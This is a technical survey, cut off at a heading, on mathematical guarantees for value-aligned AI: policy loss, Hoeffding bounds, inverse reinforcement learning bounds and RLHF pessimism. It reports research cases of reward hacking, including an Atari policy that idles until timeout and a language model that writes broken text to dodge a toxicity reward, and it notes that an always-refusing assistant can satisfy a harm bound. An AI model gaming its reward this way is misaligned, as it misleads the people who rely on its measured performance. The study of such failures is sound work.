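# Performance guarantees for value-aligned AI systems: what can be achieved in practice

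## What a performance guarantee for an aligned system states

A performance guarantee for a value-aligned AI system is a mathematical bound on how badly the system can perform by the standards of the people it serves. Developers can rarely write those standards down in full, so they train the system on demonstrations of good behaviour, people's choices between pairs of answers, or ratings. The result is a rule for acting that fits the data. A test score measures how well that rule performed on the cases tested, while a guarantee also covers untested cases, so it requires an assumption about how the two sets of cases relate.

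Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) observe in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that, in general, nobody can guarantee that a machine learning algorithm will never produce undesirable behaviour. Researchers instead prove limits that hold only under certain conditions, and most of the effort in reading such a result goes into finding those conditions.

### Policy, reward and return

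Most of these results use a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The value of a policy in a state is the average return it earns starting from that state.

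Policy loss is the difference in value between the best possible policy and the policy a system follows, measured by the person's own reward. It is also called regret, suboptimality or expected value difference. Suppose a robot carries tea from a kitchen to a desk. It can cross a thick carpet, which takes one step and spills the tea one time in five, or go through the hall, which takes two steps and spills nothing. The person at the desk assigns a reward of +10 to a full cup, −10 to a spilled one and 0 to everything else. The run ends at the desk, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the kitchen, the hall route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the carpet route is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 5.4, so a policy that takes the carpet has a policy loss of 2.7 in the kitchen.

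Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turn this quantity into a definition of alignment. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

V^max(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V^π(s) is the value of the policy in state s and V^max(s) is the best value any policy could reach there, both computed with the human's reward. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The carpet policy is ε-value aligned for any ε of 2.7 or more and for nothing smaller, even though a robot that happens to start in the hall loses nothing at all. The words "every state" make the definition strict. If only one errand in ten began in the kitchen and the rest began in the hall, the average loss would be 0.27, and a limit on the average would hide the bad route. Brown and colleagues go on to build short tests for the property.

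Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a loss measured relative to the best policy does not separate a mediocre outcome from a harmful one. In the tea example, a loss of 2.7 still leaves a return of 5.4, which is better than the 0 from a robot that stays switched off. If the best attainable return had been 2, the same loss would have meant a return of −0.7, and the person would have been better off without the robot. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare performance with a baseline, the value people get if nobody deploys the agent. An ε-guarantee rules out harm, meaning performance below this baseline, only if ε is no larger than the gap between the best value and the baseline.

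For a chat assistant, the decision model usually has a single step. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the reward and return are the same, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

### True reward and proxy reward

The calculations so far used the person's own reward. Suppose the robot's developer does not have that reward and instead programs a proxy that gives +10 for reaching the desk, however much is left in the cup. Under this proxy, the carpet scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the hall still scores 8.1. The developer could then correctly prove that the carpet policy has a loss of exactly zero under the proxy, even though the robot would spill one cup in five.

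Choosing the proxy more carefully helps less than one might expect. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, when any stochastic policy is allowed, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it scores everything alike. Even if a proxy correlates well with the true reward in the situations that an existing policy visits, optimising it can break that correlation and leave people worse off than under the old policy, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes.

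Nearly all guarantees for language models rely on a proxy at some point. Chittepu and colleagues, for instance, bound the average output of a cost model, a second network that learned to score harm from human comparisons of answers. Their theorem does not show whether people would agree with those scores, which has to be tested separately.

### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

A reader can take any result of this kind apart with the same questions:

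1. What does it bound? It may be policy loss, the frequency of harmful answers, or the average of some score.
2. By which standard of value? The true reward and a learned proxy can give opposite verdicts, as they do on the carpet.
3. Over which situations? Candidates include every state, one fixed prompt, and prompts drawn from the same source as the test data.
4. With what probability does the bound hold, and what is random: the data, the system's own sampling, or the values themselves?
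5. Under which assumptions?

ε-value alignment answers the first three within its definition: policy loss, by the human's reward, in every state of one stated environment. It leaves the last two open. A policy either has the property or lacks it, and probabilities and assumptions enter only when somebody tries to show that it does.

### Forms of guarantee

Guarantees take a handful of forms, depending on the answer to the fourth question. The table shows an example of each form for the same imaginary assistant that answers questions about medicines.

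| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | In at least 95% of random draws of test prompts, the limit computed from the test lies above the assistant's true rate of harmful answers. | The unlucky 5% of draws |
| Expected-value | Averaged over repeated rounds of calibration and use, at most 2% of answers are harmful. | How bad a single round can be |
| Worst-case | For every prompt a user could type, the chance of a harmful answer is at most 2%. | Usually, how anyone could prove it |
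| Asymptotic | As human ratings accumulate without limit, the rate of harmful answers falls to the lowest achievable. | How many ratings are enough |
| Bayesian | Given the operator's prior beliefs and the ratings so far, the harm rate is below 2% with probability 95%. | Whether the prior was reasonable |

Thomas and colleagues write the general form of a high-confidence guarantee as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. Here D is the data, a is the training algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is a user-chosen measure of bad behaviour that is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. In a simulation of insulin dosing, they used g to measure whether a new treatment policy made dangerously low blood sugar more common than the old one did. δ is the maximum allowed probability that the whole procedure returns an unacceptable policy.

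An expected-value guarantee gives less assurance about any single deployment than a limit that holds with high confidence. The usual source for it is *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), whose method uses calibration data to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case below a chosen level. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) compares the two forms and points out that the resulting risk is random, because the threshold depends on which data the operator happened to draw. An average harm rate of 2% allows a rate of 1% in nine calibration rounds out of ten and 11% in the tenth. Each form also implies a looser guarantee of the other form. By Markov's inequality, if the average is 2%, the harm rate can be 20% or more in at most a tenth of rounds. Conversely, a 2% limit that holds with 95% confidence keeps the average at or below 0.95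 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%.

Both forms usually concern a mean over situations, which can be the wrong measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, average performance does not summarise the risk, because the risk is in the tail. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say that the guarantee needed in practice depends on the stakes. A limit on the fraction of errors may be enough when a few bad actions cannot do serious damage, but people need something closer to a worst-case bound when a single action can be disastrous.

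Asymptotic results describe the limit a process approaches. Brown and colleagues point out that much work on value alignment aims for a learner whose values converge to its teacher's, but gives the teacher no way to check whether they have converged. Buhl and colleagues use "asymptotic guarantee" slightly differently, for an argument that high enough performance in training implies approximate alignment. They had no established method for showing that a training run had reached that level of performance.

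A Bayesian guarantee assigns the harm rate a probability distribution given the observed data, whereas a high-confidence guarantee treats the harm rate as fixed but unknown and the data as random. Marklund and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach to values, treating the true reward as random because the designer is unsure which specification is right. The designer could in principle spell out their own preferences given enough time, but has not done so. A guarantee of this kind depends on a prior, and there may be too little data to correct that prior if it is wrong.

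### A simple bound, derived in full

Suppose an operator draws n prompts at random, lets the finished assistant answer each one, and has every answer scored for harm from 0 (none) to 1 (severe). Let m be the mean of the scores X₁, …, Xₙ, and let μ be the true mean over all prompts from the same source. The operator knows m and wants an upper limit on μ.

The risk is an unlucky sample, in which m falls below μ by some amount t or more. For any positive number s,

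P(μ − m ≥ t) = P(exp(s·Σ(μ − Xᵢ)) ≥ exp(s·n·t)).

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level c with probability at most its average divided by c. Because the scores are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so

P(μ − m ≥ t) ≤ exp(−s·n·t) × E[exp(s(μ − X₁))] × … × E[exp(s(μ − Xₙ))].

A lemma of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding caps each of these averages at exp(s²/8) for a score confined to an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(−s·n·t + n·s²/8). This is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting exp(−2nt²) = δ and solving for t gives Hoeffding's inequality in the form the operator needs: with probability at least 1 − δ,

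μ ≤ m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 4,000 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is √(2.996/8,000), or about 0.019, so an assistant with a measured mean of 0.010 gets a limit of 0.029. Lowering δ to 0.001 for greater confidence raises the margin only to 0.029. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, and a margin of 0.001 at δ = 0.05 would take about 1.5 million. Chittepu and colleagues, whose safety test also has 4,000 prompts, offer this bound as an alternative to the t-test in their main method. On a scale from a to b, the margin is multiplied by b − a.

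The derivation used independence to split the average of a product, but real tests often violate this assumption. If the operator collects 20 answers to each of 200 prompts, the 4,000 scores are clustered by prompt, and according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, treating repeated answers as independent understates the error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a standard error of 1.34 where the naive formula gave 0.44. One safe fix is to average the scores within each prompt first and apply the inequality to the 200 averages, which raises the margin from 0.019 to 0.087. Another is to model the clusters explicitly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses a Bayesian model for this because there is no ready-made classical method.

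The limit also applies only to prompts from the source the operator sampled. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, but they acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to get round the safeguards. If a tenth of real use comes from a source the test did not cover, the rate for that tenth could be as high as 1, so the overall limit rises from 0.029 to 0.9 × 0.029 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.13.

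Finally, the scores have to measure harm. Suppose a model, the judge, marks each answer safe or harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is then at most the rate of flagged answers plus the judge's error rate. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, computed upper limits on that error rate, each with 95% confidence. The lowest limit they found on BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled prompts and answers, is 0.169. If that limit held for an operator's judge on the operator's kind of prompts and answers, the operator could claim a harm rate of at most 0.010 + 0.019 + 0.169, or about 0.20. The confidence in that claim would be 90%, because either bound might fail. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the judge, so testing more prompts would barely reduce it.

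### How a guarantee can be true and vacuous

A bound is vacuous when it is correct but gives no information, such as an upper limit of 1 on the probability of harm. The simple formula gives a vacuous bound at n = 1, where the margin is 1.22 and so exceeds 1. A lower limit of zero is also vacuous, because it holds for every model. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answers to one risky prompt and saw no harmful ones at the lower of two randomness settings, so the standard interval gave a lower limit of zero.

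Large amounts of data do not always cure this, and the reason is selection. Hoeffding's inequality as derived above requires that the assistant was fixed before the test. A developer who tries 20 versions on the same prompts and releases the best has given luck 20 chances, and to keep the overall failure probability at δ must allow each version only δ/20. With 4,000 prompts the margin goes from 0.019 to 0.027, which is tolerable. Training on the test data is selection on a vastly larger scale. If k bits suffice to describe the trained part of a model, training has in effect picked one of 2^k candidates, and the margin becomes

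√((k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Lamb and colleagues ran into this problem even with a sharper version of the bound. They adapted existing safety judges with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and certified them on the training data itself. On BeaverTails, the LoRA adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Even at the low end, the formula above gives a margin of 0.96 before adding any measured errors, and the certificates that Lamb and colleagues computed for LoRA came out at 1.000, which makes them useless as guarantees. Replacing LoRA with a far more compact adaptor, which can take as few as 80 bits, raised the judges' test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points but lowered the certificates to between 0.169 and 0.226.

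A tight bound can also be useless in practice if a worthless system satisfies it. The method of Chittepu and colleagues returns "No Solution Found" when a candidate fails the safety test, and this outcome counts as safe under the theorem. An algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the guarantee without ever producing an assistant. An assistant that refused every request would also satisfy a limit on harm, provided the harm score did not count refusals. A limit on harm therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of usefulness. Policy loss does penalise useless answers, so a limit on it is harder to prove.

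## Bounds on policy loss when values are learned from demonstrations

Policy loss depends on the person's own reward, which a system that learns from demonstrations never observes. It has only a record of what the person did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from that record a reward that would explain the person's choices. A developer can then train a policy on the inferred reward, but still needs to know how much true reward that policy might be losing.

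### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

The task is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer. Suppose the person in the tea example carries the cup themselves and always goes through the hall. The reward for a full cup is still +10, and the reward for a spilled one is an unknown x. From the kitchen, the hall is worth 8.1 and the carpet is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2x) = 7.2 + 0.18x, so the hall is the better route whenever x is below 5. The person would take the hall whether x is 0 or −1,000, but a robot that takes the carpet has a policy loss of 0.9 in the first case and 180.9 in the second. If the person always chooses the better route, watching more trips will never distinguish the two cases.

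The reward's scale is also ambiguous, because doubling every reward doubles the loss without changing the best behaviour. A bound on the loss is therefore meaningful only once the scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the absolute values of the reward's weights to add up to 1. This also excludes a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal, but infinitely many rewards can still fit the same demonstrations.

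### Matching the demonstrator

One way round the ambiguity is to find a policy that does well under every candidate reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights add up to at most 1. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), where the vector μ(π) holds its feature counts: the average discounted total of each feature along a run. Two policies with similar feature counts must have similar values, whatever the weights:

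|V(demonstrator) − V(π)| = |w·(μ(demonstrator) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖μ(demonstrator) − μ(π)‖₂.

In the tea example, let the features be "delivers a full cup" and "delivers a spilled cup". The hall has feature counts of (0.81, 0) and the carpet has (0.72, 0.18), so the distance between them is 0.201. The absolute values of the person's weights, +10 and −10, sum to 20, so the bound is 4.0 in the original units, while the true loss is 2.7. Brown and Niekum derive a slightly tighter bound. The worst possible reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap, so the loss cannot exceed that gap. Here the gap is 0.18, or 3.6 in the original units.

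The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. A random mixture of the resulting policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator, even though the algorithm may never recover the true weights. Because the demonstrator's feature counts come from a limited number of runs, the result is a high-confidence guarantee. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

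m ≥ (2d / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2d/δ),

where d is the number of features. With 8 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is 9,230 demonstrations.

A learner that matches feature counts does almost as well as the demonstrator, but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this ceiling by treating the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the least favourable weights. If the developer knows which features are good and which are bad, the learner can outperform a poor demonstrator. Their guarantee has the form V(π) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v − ε, where v, the value of the game, is never negative. It requires

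m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) × ln(2d/δ).

Here ε′ is a third of what remains after subtracting several approximation errors from ε. If those errors are zero, the earlier example needs 10,383 demonstrations, slightly more than before. With 1,000 features, the number rises only to about 19,000, whereas Abbeel and Ng's formula gives 2.1 million.

One of the subtracted errors does not shrink with more data. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of the features by up to r in some state, the guaranteed return falls by 2r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a mismatch of 0.05 lowers it by 1. Both theorems bound performance relative to the demonstrator's, so they limit policy loss only when the demonstrator is optimal. For example, a robot could learn to cross the carpet from a person who habitually does so, and both guarantees would still hold.

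### A bound from likely rewards

The worst-case argument gives full weight to rewards that the demonstrations make very improbable. Brown and Niekum concentrate on the likely ones by using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it with each observed choice. The result is the posterior, a distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. The update requires a model of how people choose, and the usual one allows for mistakes:

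P(action a in state s, given reward R) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the value, under R, of taking action a and then acting optimally, and the sum runs over all actions b. The number c is the person's reliability. At c = 0 they choose at random, and at very large c they almost always choose the best action. With c = 1 in the tea example, a person takes the hall 94% of the time if a spill is worth −10, but 29% if it is worth +10. Observing a single trip through the hall therefore multiplies the odds of −10 against +10 by about 3.2.

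To bound the loss of any policy, including one that somebody wrote by hand, the procedure is:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior. The sampler, a Markov chain, repeatedly proposes a small change to the weights, computes how well the new reward explains the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects the change. Every proposal requires solving for the best behaviour under the proposed reward.
2. Under each sampled reward, compute the loss of the policy being tested.
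3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = ⌈Nα + z·√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, α is the chosen quantile of the loss, and z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability 1 − δ.
5. Return the k-th loss.

For N = 2,000, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 1,900 and the second is 1.645 × √95 = 16.03. Subtracting the formula's ½ gives 1,915.53, so k = 1,916. A plain estimate of the 95th percentile would use the 1,900th loss, and the extra 16 places allow for the chance that the sampler drew too few of the rewards that produce large losses. The formula comes from the binomial distribution, since each draw falls below the true quantile with probability α. It assumes that the draws are independent. Neighbouring steps of a Markov chain resemble each other, so Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th.

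The three approaches give different answers to the five questions:

| | Feature matching | Game against the worst weights | Quantile of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Shortfall from the demonstrator | Shortfall from the demonstrator | Policy loss |
| Standard of value | Every weighting of the known features | Every weighting with the right signs | Weightings that are likely given the demonstrations |
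| Situations | Average over starting states | Average over starting states | Average over starting states |
| Probability | 1 − δ over draws of demonstrations | 1 − δ over draws of demonstrations | A share α of the posterior, estimated with confidence 1 − δ |
| Main assumptions | Right features, enough demonstrations | Right features and signs, enough demonstrations | Right features, prior and model of human error |

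### Results on grids and in simulated traffic

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random worlds of 9 × 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight types of terrain with unknown rewards, and 30% of moves slipped sideways. The policy came from the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng, which allowed a direct comparison with the theorem of Syed and Schapire. The average bounds were:

| Demonstrations | Posterior bound (α = 0.95) | Syed and Schapire's bound |
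|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. In these worlds the rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1, so with γ = 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound exceeds 10, and is therefore vacuous, for roughly the first 200 demonstrations.

The posterior bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. The test conditions were favourable, because the experimenters drew the true rewards at random from the range that the uniform prior covered, and the demonstrator made no mistakes.

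The driving experiment had no official true reward. It tested whether the bounds could rank three policies after one 100-step demonstration, in which a car changed lanes at random, hit nothing and stayed on the road.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | Posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
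| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the car that seeks collisions above the safe one because it depends on the largest gap in feature counts. A car is in some lane at every step but collides only occasionally, so the largest gap came from how often the safe car drives in the right lane. The posterior bound also uses the demonstrator's individual choices, which make it unlikely that lanes matter more than crashes, and it ranks the three policies correctly.

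### Where the 95% comes from

The posterior bound involves two probabilities, but neither is the frequency with which real robots will stay within the bound. The confidence 1 − δ accounts only for sampling error, which shrinks as more samples are drawn. With 200,000 samples, k is 190,160, barely above the plain 95th percentile. The quantile α is a share of the posterior, so its reliability depends on the quality of the prior, the features and the model of human error.

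The tea example shows how much the bound can depend on the prior. Suppose the person reliably picks the better route and the robot's prior for x, the reward for a spill, is uniform between −10 and +10. After the person makes one trip through the hall, x lies between −10 and 5, and the carpet policy's loss is spread evenly between 0 and 2.7. The 95th percentile gives a bound of about 2.6. This is slightly too low if a spill is really worth −10, since the loss is then 2.7. If the prior had extended down to −100, the same demonstration would have given a bound of about 18.

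Missing features cause errors that go unnoticed. If the person avoids the carpet because it is an heirloom, but the robot's features describe only the state of the cup, the posterior cannot include the true reward. The robot will attribute the detour to a dislike of spills, and more demonstrations will make it more confident in that explanation.

Of their assumptions, Brown and Niekum tested the model of human error most directly. They made the demonstrator act at random in 20% of steps and varied c. When c was above 1 and at most 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. At c = 50, they often fell below the true loss because the method treated random actions as deliberate choices and fitted the reward to them. This value is within the range of 25 to 500 used in earlier studies with expert demonstrators.

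Systematic errors are harder to handle than random slips. Suppose the person dislikes spills but always takes the carpet, because they have never noticed how often the tea spills there. With c = 1, each carpet trip is about 11 times as likely if spills are worth +10 as if they are worth −10, so ten trips multiply the odds in favour of +10 by more than 30 billion. The bound for the carpet policy would then be close to zero, while its true loss is 2.7. Brown and Niekum remove repeated pairs of state and action from the data, which helps when one mistake recurs in one place but would not help if the person made the same mistake in many rooms.

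### Bayesian REX and larger problems

Solving for the best behaviour at every step of the sampler is quick on a grid of 81 cells, but for an Atari video game a single sample takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics card. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids solving for the best behaviour with a method called Bayesian REX, which learns from rankings of demonstrations. It uses a standard model of preference comparisons in which the probability of preferring one run to another depends only on their total rewards, and these can be computed without planning. The method first trains a network to reduce each game screen to 64 features, then freezes the network and samples only the weights on those features. With 66 pairwise rankings, it produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

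Brown and colleagues' faster method computes a lower bound on the policy's return instead of bounding policy loss, which would still require finding the best attainable value under every sampled reward. The return is measured in units of the learned reward, whose weight vector is scaled to a fixed length. The Atari experiments could therefore test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not how often the bounds hold.

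In the game Beam Rider, ranking policies by their lower limits exposed a case of reward hacking. A policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps, and it earned a higher average predicted return than any real player, although its game score was zero. Its lower limit was −1,557, against 31.5 for the best ordinary policy. In Breakout, a developer who trusted the limits would have chosen a useless policy over an excellent one. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, while the best demonstration scored 32, yet its lower limit was −370. A policy that never released the ball scored nothing and received a limit of 1.0. After the experimenters added one ranked run from each policy, the limits changed to 289 for the better policy and −13.5 for the other. The first limits were cautious because the demonstrations included nothing like the better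 policy's play.

### When to stop asking for demonstrations

A robot can also use a bound that needs few demonstrations to decide when it has seen enough. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022), the robot recomputes the posterior bound as demonstrations arrive and stops once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. Policy loss is divided by the loss of a random policy, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. Repeated checking would invalidate a simple Hoeffding bound, because the robot may stop when the bound is low by chance. It does not invalidate a posterior probability, provided the prior and the model of the person are right.

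Abbeel and Ng's formula would require 1,624,056 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1 on small grids. In a similar 5 × 5 world, the posterior bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. When Trinh and colleagues added suboptimal demonstrations, the robot stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as less than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

In a study with 11 people and a threshold of 0.3, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of states on a grid and 25% in a driving task. People made suboptimal choices in 14% of the grid demonstrations and 8% of the driving ones, sometimes departing from a reward they had designed themselves. On average, they rated the resulting policies above 4 out of 5, which was higher than for two simpler stopping rules, but the differences were not statistically significant.

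A robot can learn from fewer demonstrations if it chooses the states in which it asks for them. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound to pick the next query, and Trinh and colleagues needed about 13% fewer states when they did the same. However, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a high loss from one starting state may come from a bad choice several steps later. Their method asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about where the current policy errs. They prove that this process ends, because the initial uncertainty is finite and, as long as no policy has a loss below ε with posterior probability 1 − δ, there is some state where watching the person yields at least a fixed amount of information.

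For 100 states, 4 actions, a reliability of 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem bounds the expected number of demonstrations at about 1.5 trillion, which is far too many to be practical. In experiments on 10 × 10 grids with the same reliability, ε and δ, a variant of the method met the criterion within 50 queries. The theorem establishes that learning will eventually succeed, but the experiments give the useful estimate of how soon.

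Two papers try to weaken the other assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives confidence sets, which are regions built to contain the true reward parameters with a stated probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far they fall short. It proves that if the demonstrators differ in a certain way, a finite number of them can rule out every reward under which the ideal behaviour would be suboptimal by at least a chosen margin. The proof does not show how many demonstrators are needed.

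### What stops these bounds at language models

The tasks so far are grids, simple driving simulators, a lunar lander and Atari games. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The demonstrations were continuations of about 20 tokens, written by a model trained to avoid toxic text. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the network's frozen internal features. The values to recover were those of an automatic toxicity classifier.

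Bou and colleagues updated the posterior in five rounds. Training a model on the reward inferred after the first round led to reward hacking, and the model wrote repetitive, broken-off text that merely avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did. They measured calibration, the width of the posterior and the effect of training, but did not compute a bound on policy loss. A narrowing posterior cannot replace such a bound, because a posterior also narrows when the features or the model of choice are wrong.

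Policy loss is itself hard to calculate. With N = 2,000, the calculation requires the best attainable value under each of 2,000 different rewards, and for a language model each value requires a separate training run. Training also doesn't prove that the policy it finds is the best one. If a better policy exists, the computed loss is too small and the upper bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. Features are an even harder problem, because nobody has a list of text properties whose weighted sum is known to represent human values. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) lists performance bounds for any type of human feedback as a research goal.

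Rare prompts limit how well any learner can perform, however much computation it uses. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves lower bounds on the loss of any learner by giving one prompt a small probability of about ln(1/(8δ))/(2m), where m is the number of demonstrations. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, that probability is 0.13%, and there is a 28% chance that no demonstration includes the prompt. The learner then has to guess what the demonstrator would have done. On a scale from 0 to 1, a wrong guess adds only about 0.001 to the average loss, even though the loss on that prompt may be 1.

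## Bounds for systems trained on human preference comparisons

Developers of chat assistants often replace demonstrations with comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a policy. The developer first trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, to give the preferred answers higher scores. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes assistants with up to 52 billion parameters trained this way.

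Because the reward model is a proxy for the true reward, a guarantee has to use people's choices to bound how much true reward the trained policy loses.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its free constant

Most of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If r(x, a) is the reward of answer a to prompt x, a person prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

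Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person choosing between two options with equal rewards is equally likely to pick either. If the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. How often people pick the worse option therefore determines the scale of the rewards, which can't be inferred from the choices of someone who never makes mistakes.

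The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 2 from the reward of every answer to another changes no probability, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect policy loss, because it shifts the value of every policy equally, but it does matter for claims about absolute quality. If both answers to a question about drug doses are dangerous, the comparison shows only which is less dangerous. A guarantee based on comparisons can therefore show that a policy is close to the best available one without showing that the best one is acceptable.

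Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, remove the constant by measuring each policy's reward relative to a baseline policy's reward on the same prompts. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, model people who plan ahead and choose noisily at each step. They remove the same ambiguity by assigning a value of zero to one action in every state.

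### From comparisons to a bound

The standard method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward to the N comparisons by minimising the loss L(r) = −(1/N) Σ ln P_r(choice i), where P_r is the Bradley-Terry probability under reward r.
2. Keep every candidate reward whose loss is close to the minimum. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a suitable margin makes this set contain the true reward with high probability.
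3. For each policy π and each reward r in the set, compute the advantage A_r(π), which is the average reward of π minus that of the baseline.
4. Choose the policy π̂ whose lowest advantage over the whole set is highest.

The last step is called pessimism. Liu and colleagues show why it is needed with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a beat b. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, lowers the probability of b to zero but can leave half the probability on c, which was not in the comparison. A pessimistic learner avoids c because the data are consistent with c having the lowest possible reward.

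The proof is short. Let r* be the true reward, let π be any policy chosen for comparison, and let r̃ be the reward in the set that is least favourable to π. If the set contains r*, then

A_r*(π̂) ≥ min_r A_r(π̂) ≥ min_r A_r(π) = A_r̃(π).

The first inequality holds because r* is one of the rewards in the minimum, and the second because π̂ has the highest minimum of all policies. Rearranging gives

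A_r*(π) − A_r*(π̂) ≤ A_r*(π) − A_r̃(π).

The left side is the true reward that π̂ loses relative to π, and the right side is r̃'s error in evaluating π. Since r̃ fits the comparisons, its typical error on them is at most about √(complexity/N), where complexity measures the variety of candidate rewards. Its error on π's answers may be larger, by a factor of at most the coverage coefficient C, so the loss is at most roughly C × √(complexity/N).

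The only policy on the right side of the bound is the comparison policy π. Without pessimism, the bound would also include the reward model's error on the trained policy's answers, and training selects for answers that the reward model overrates.

### An exact theorem

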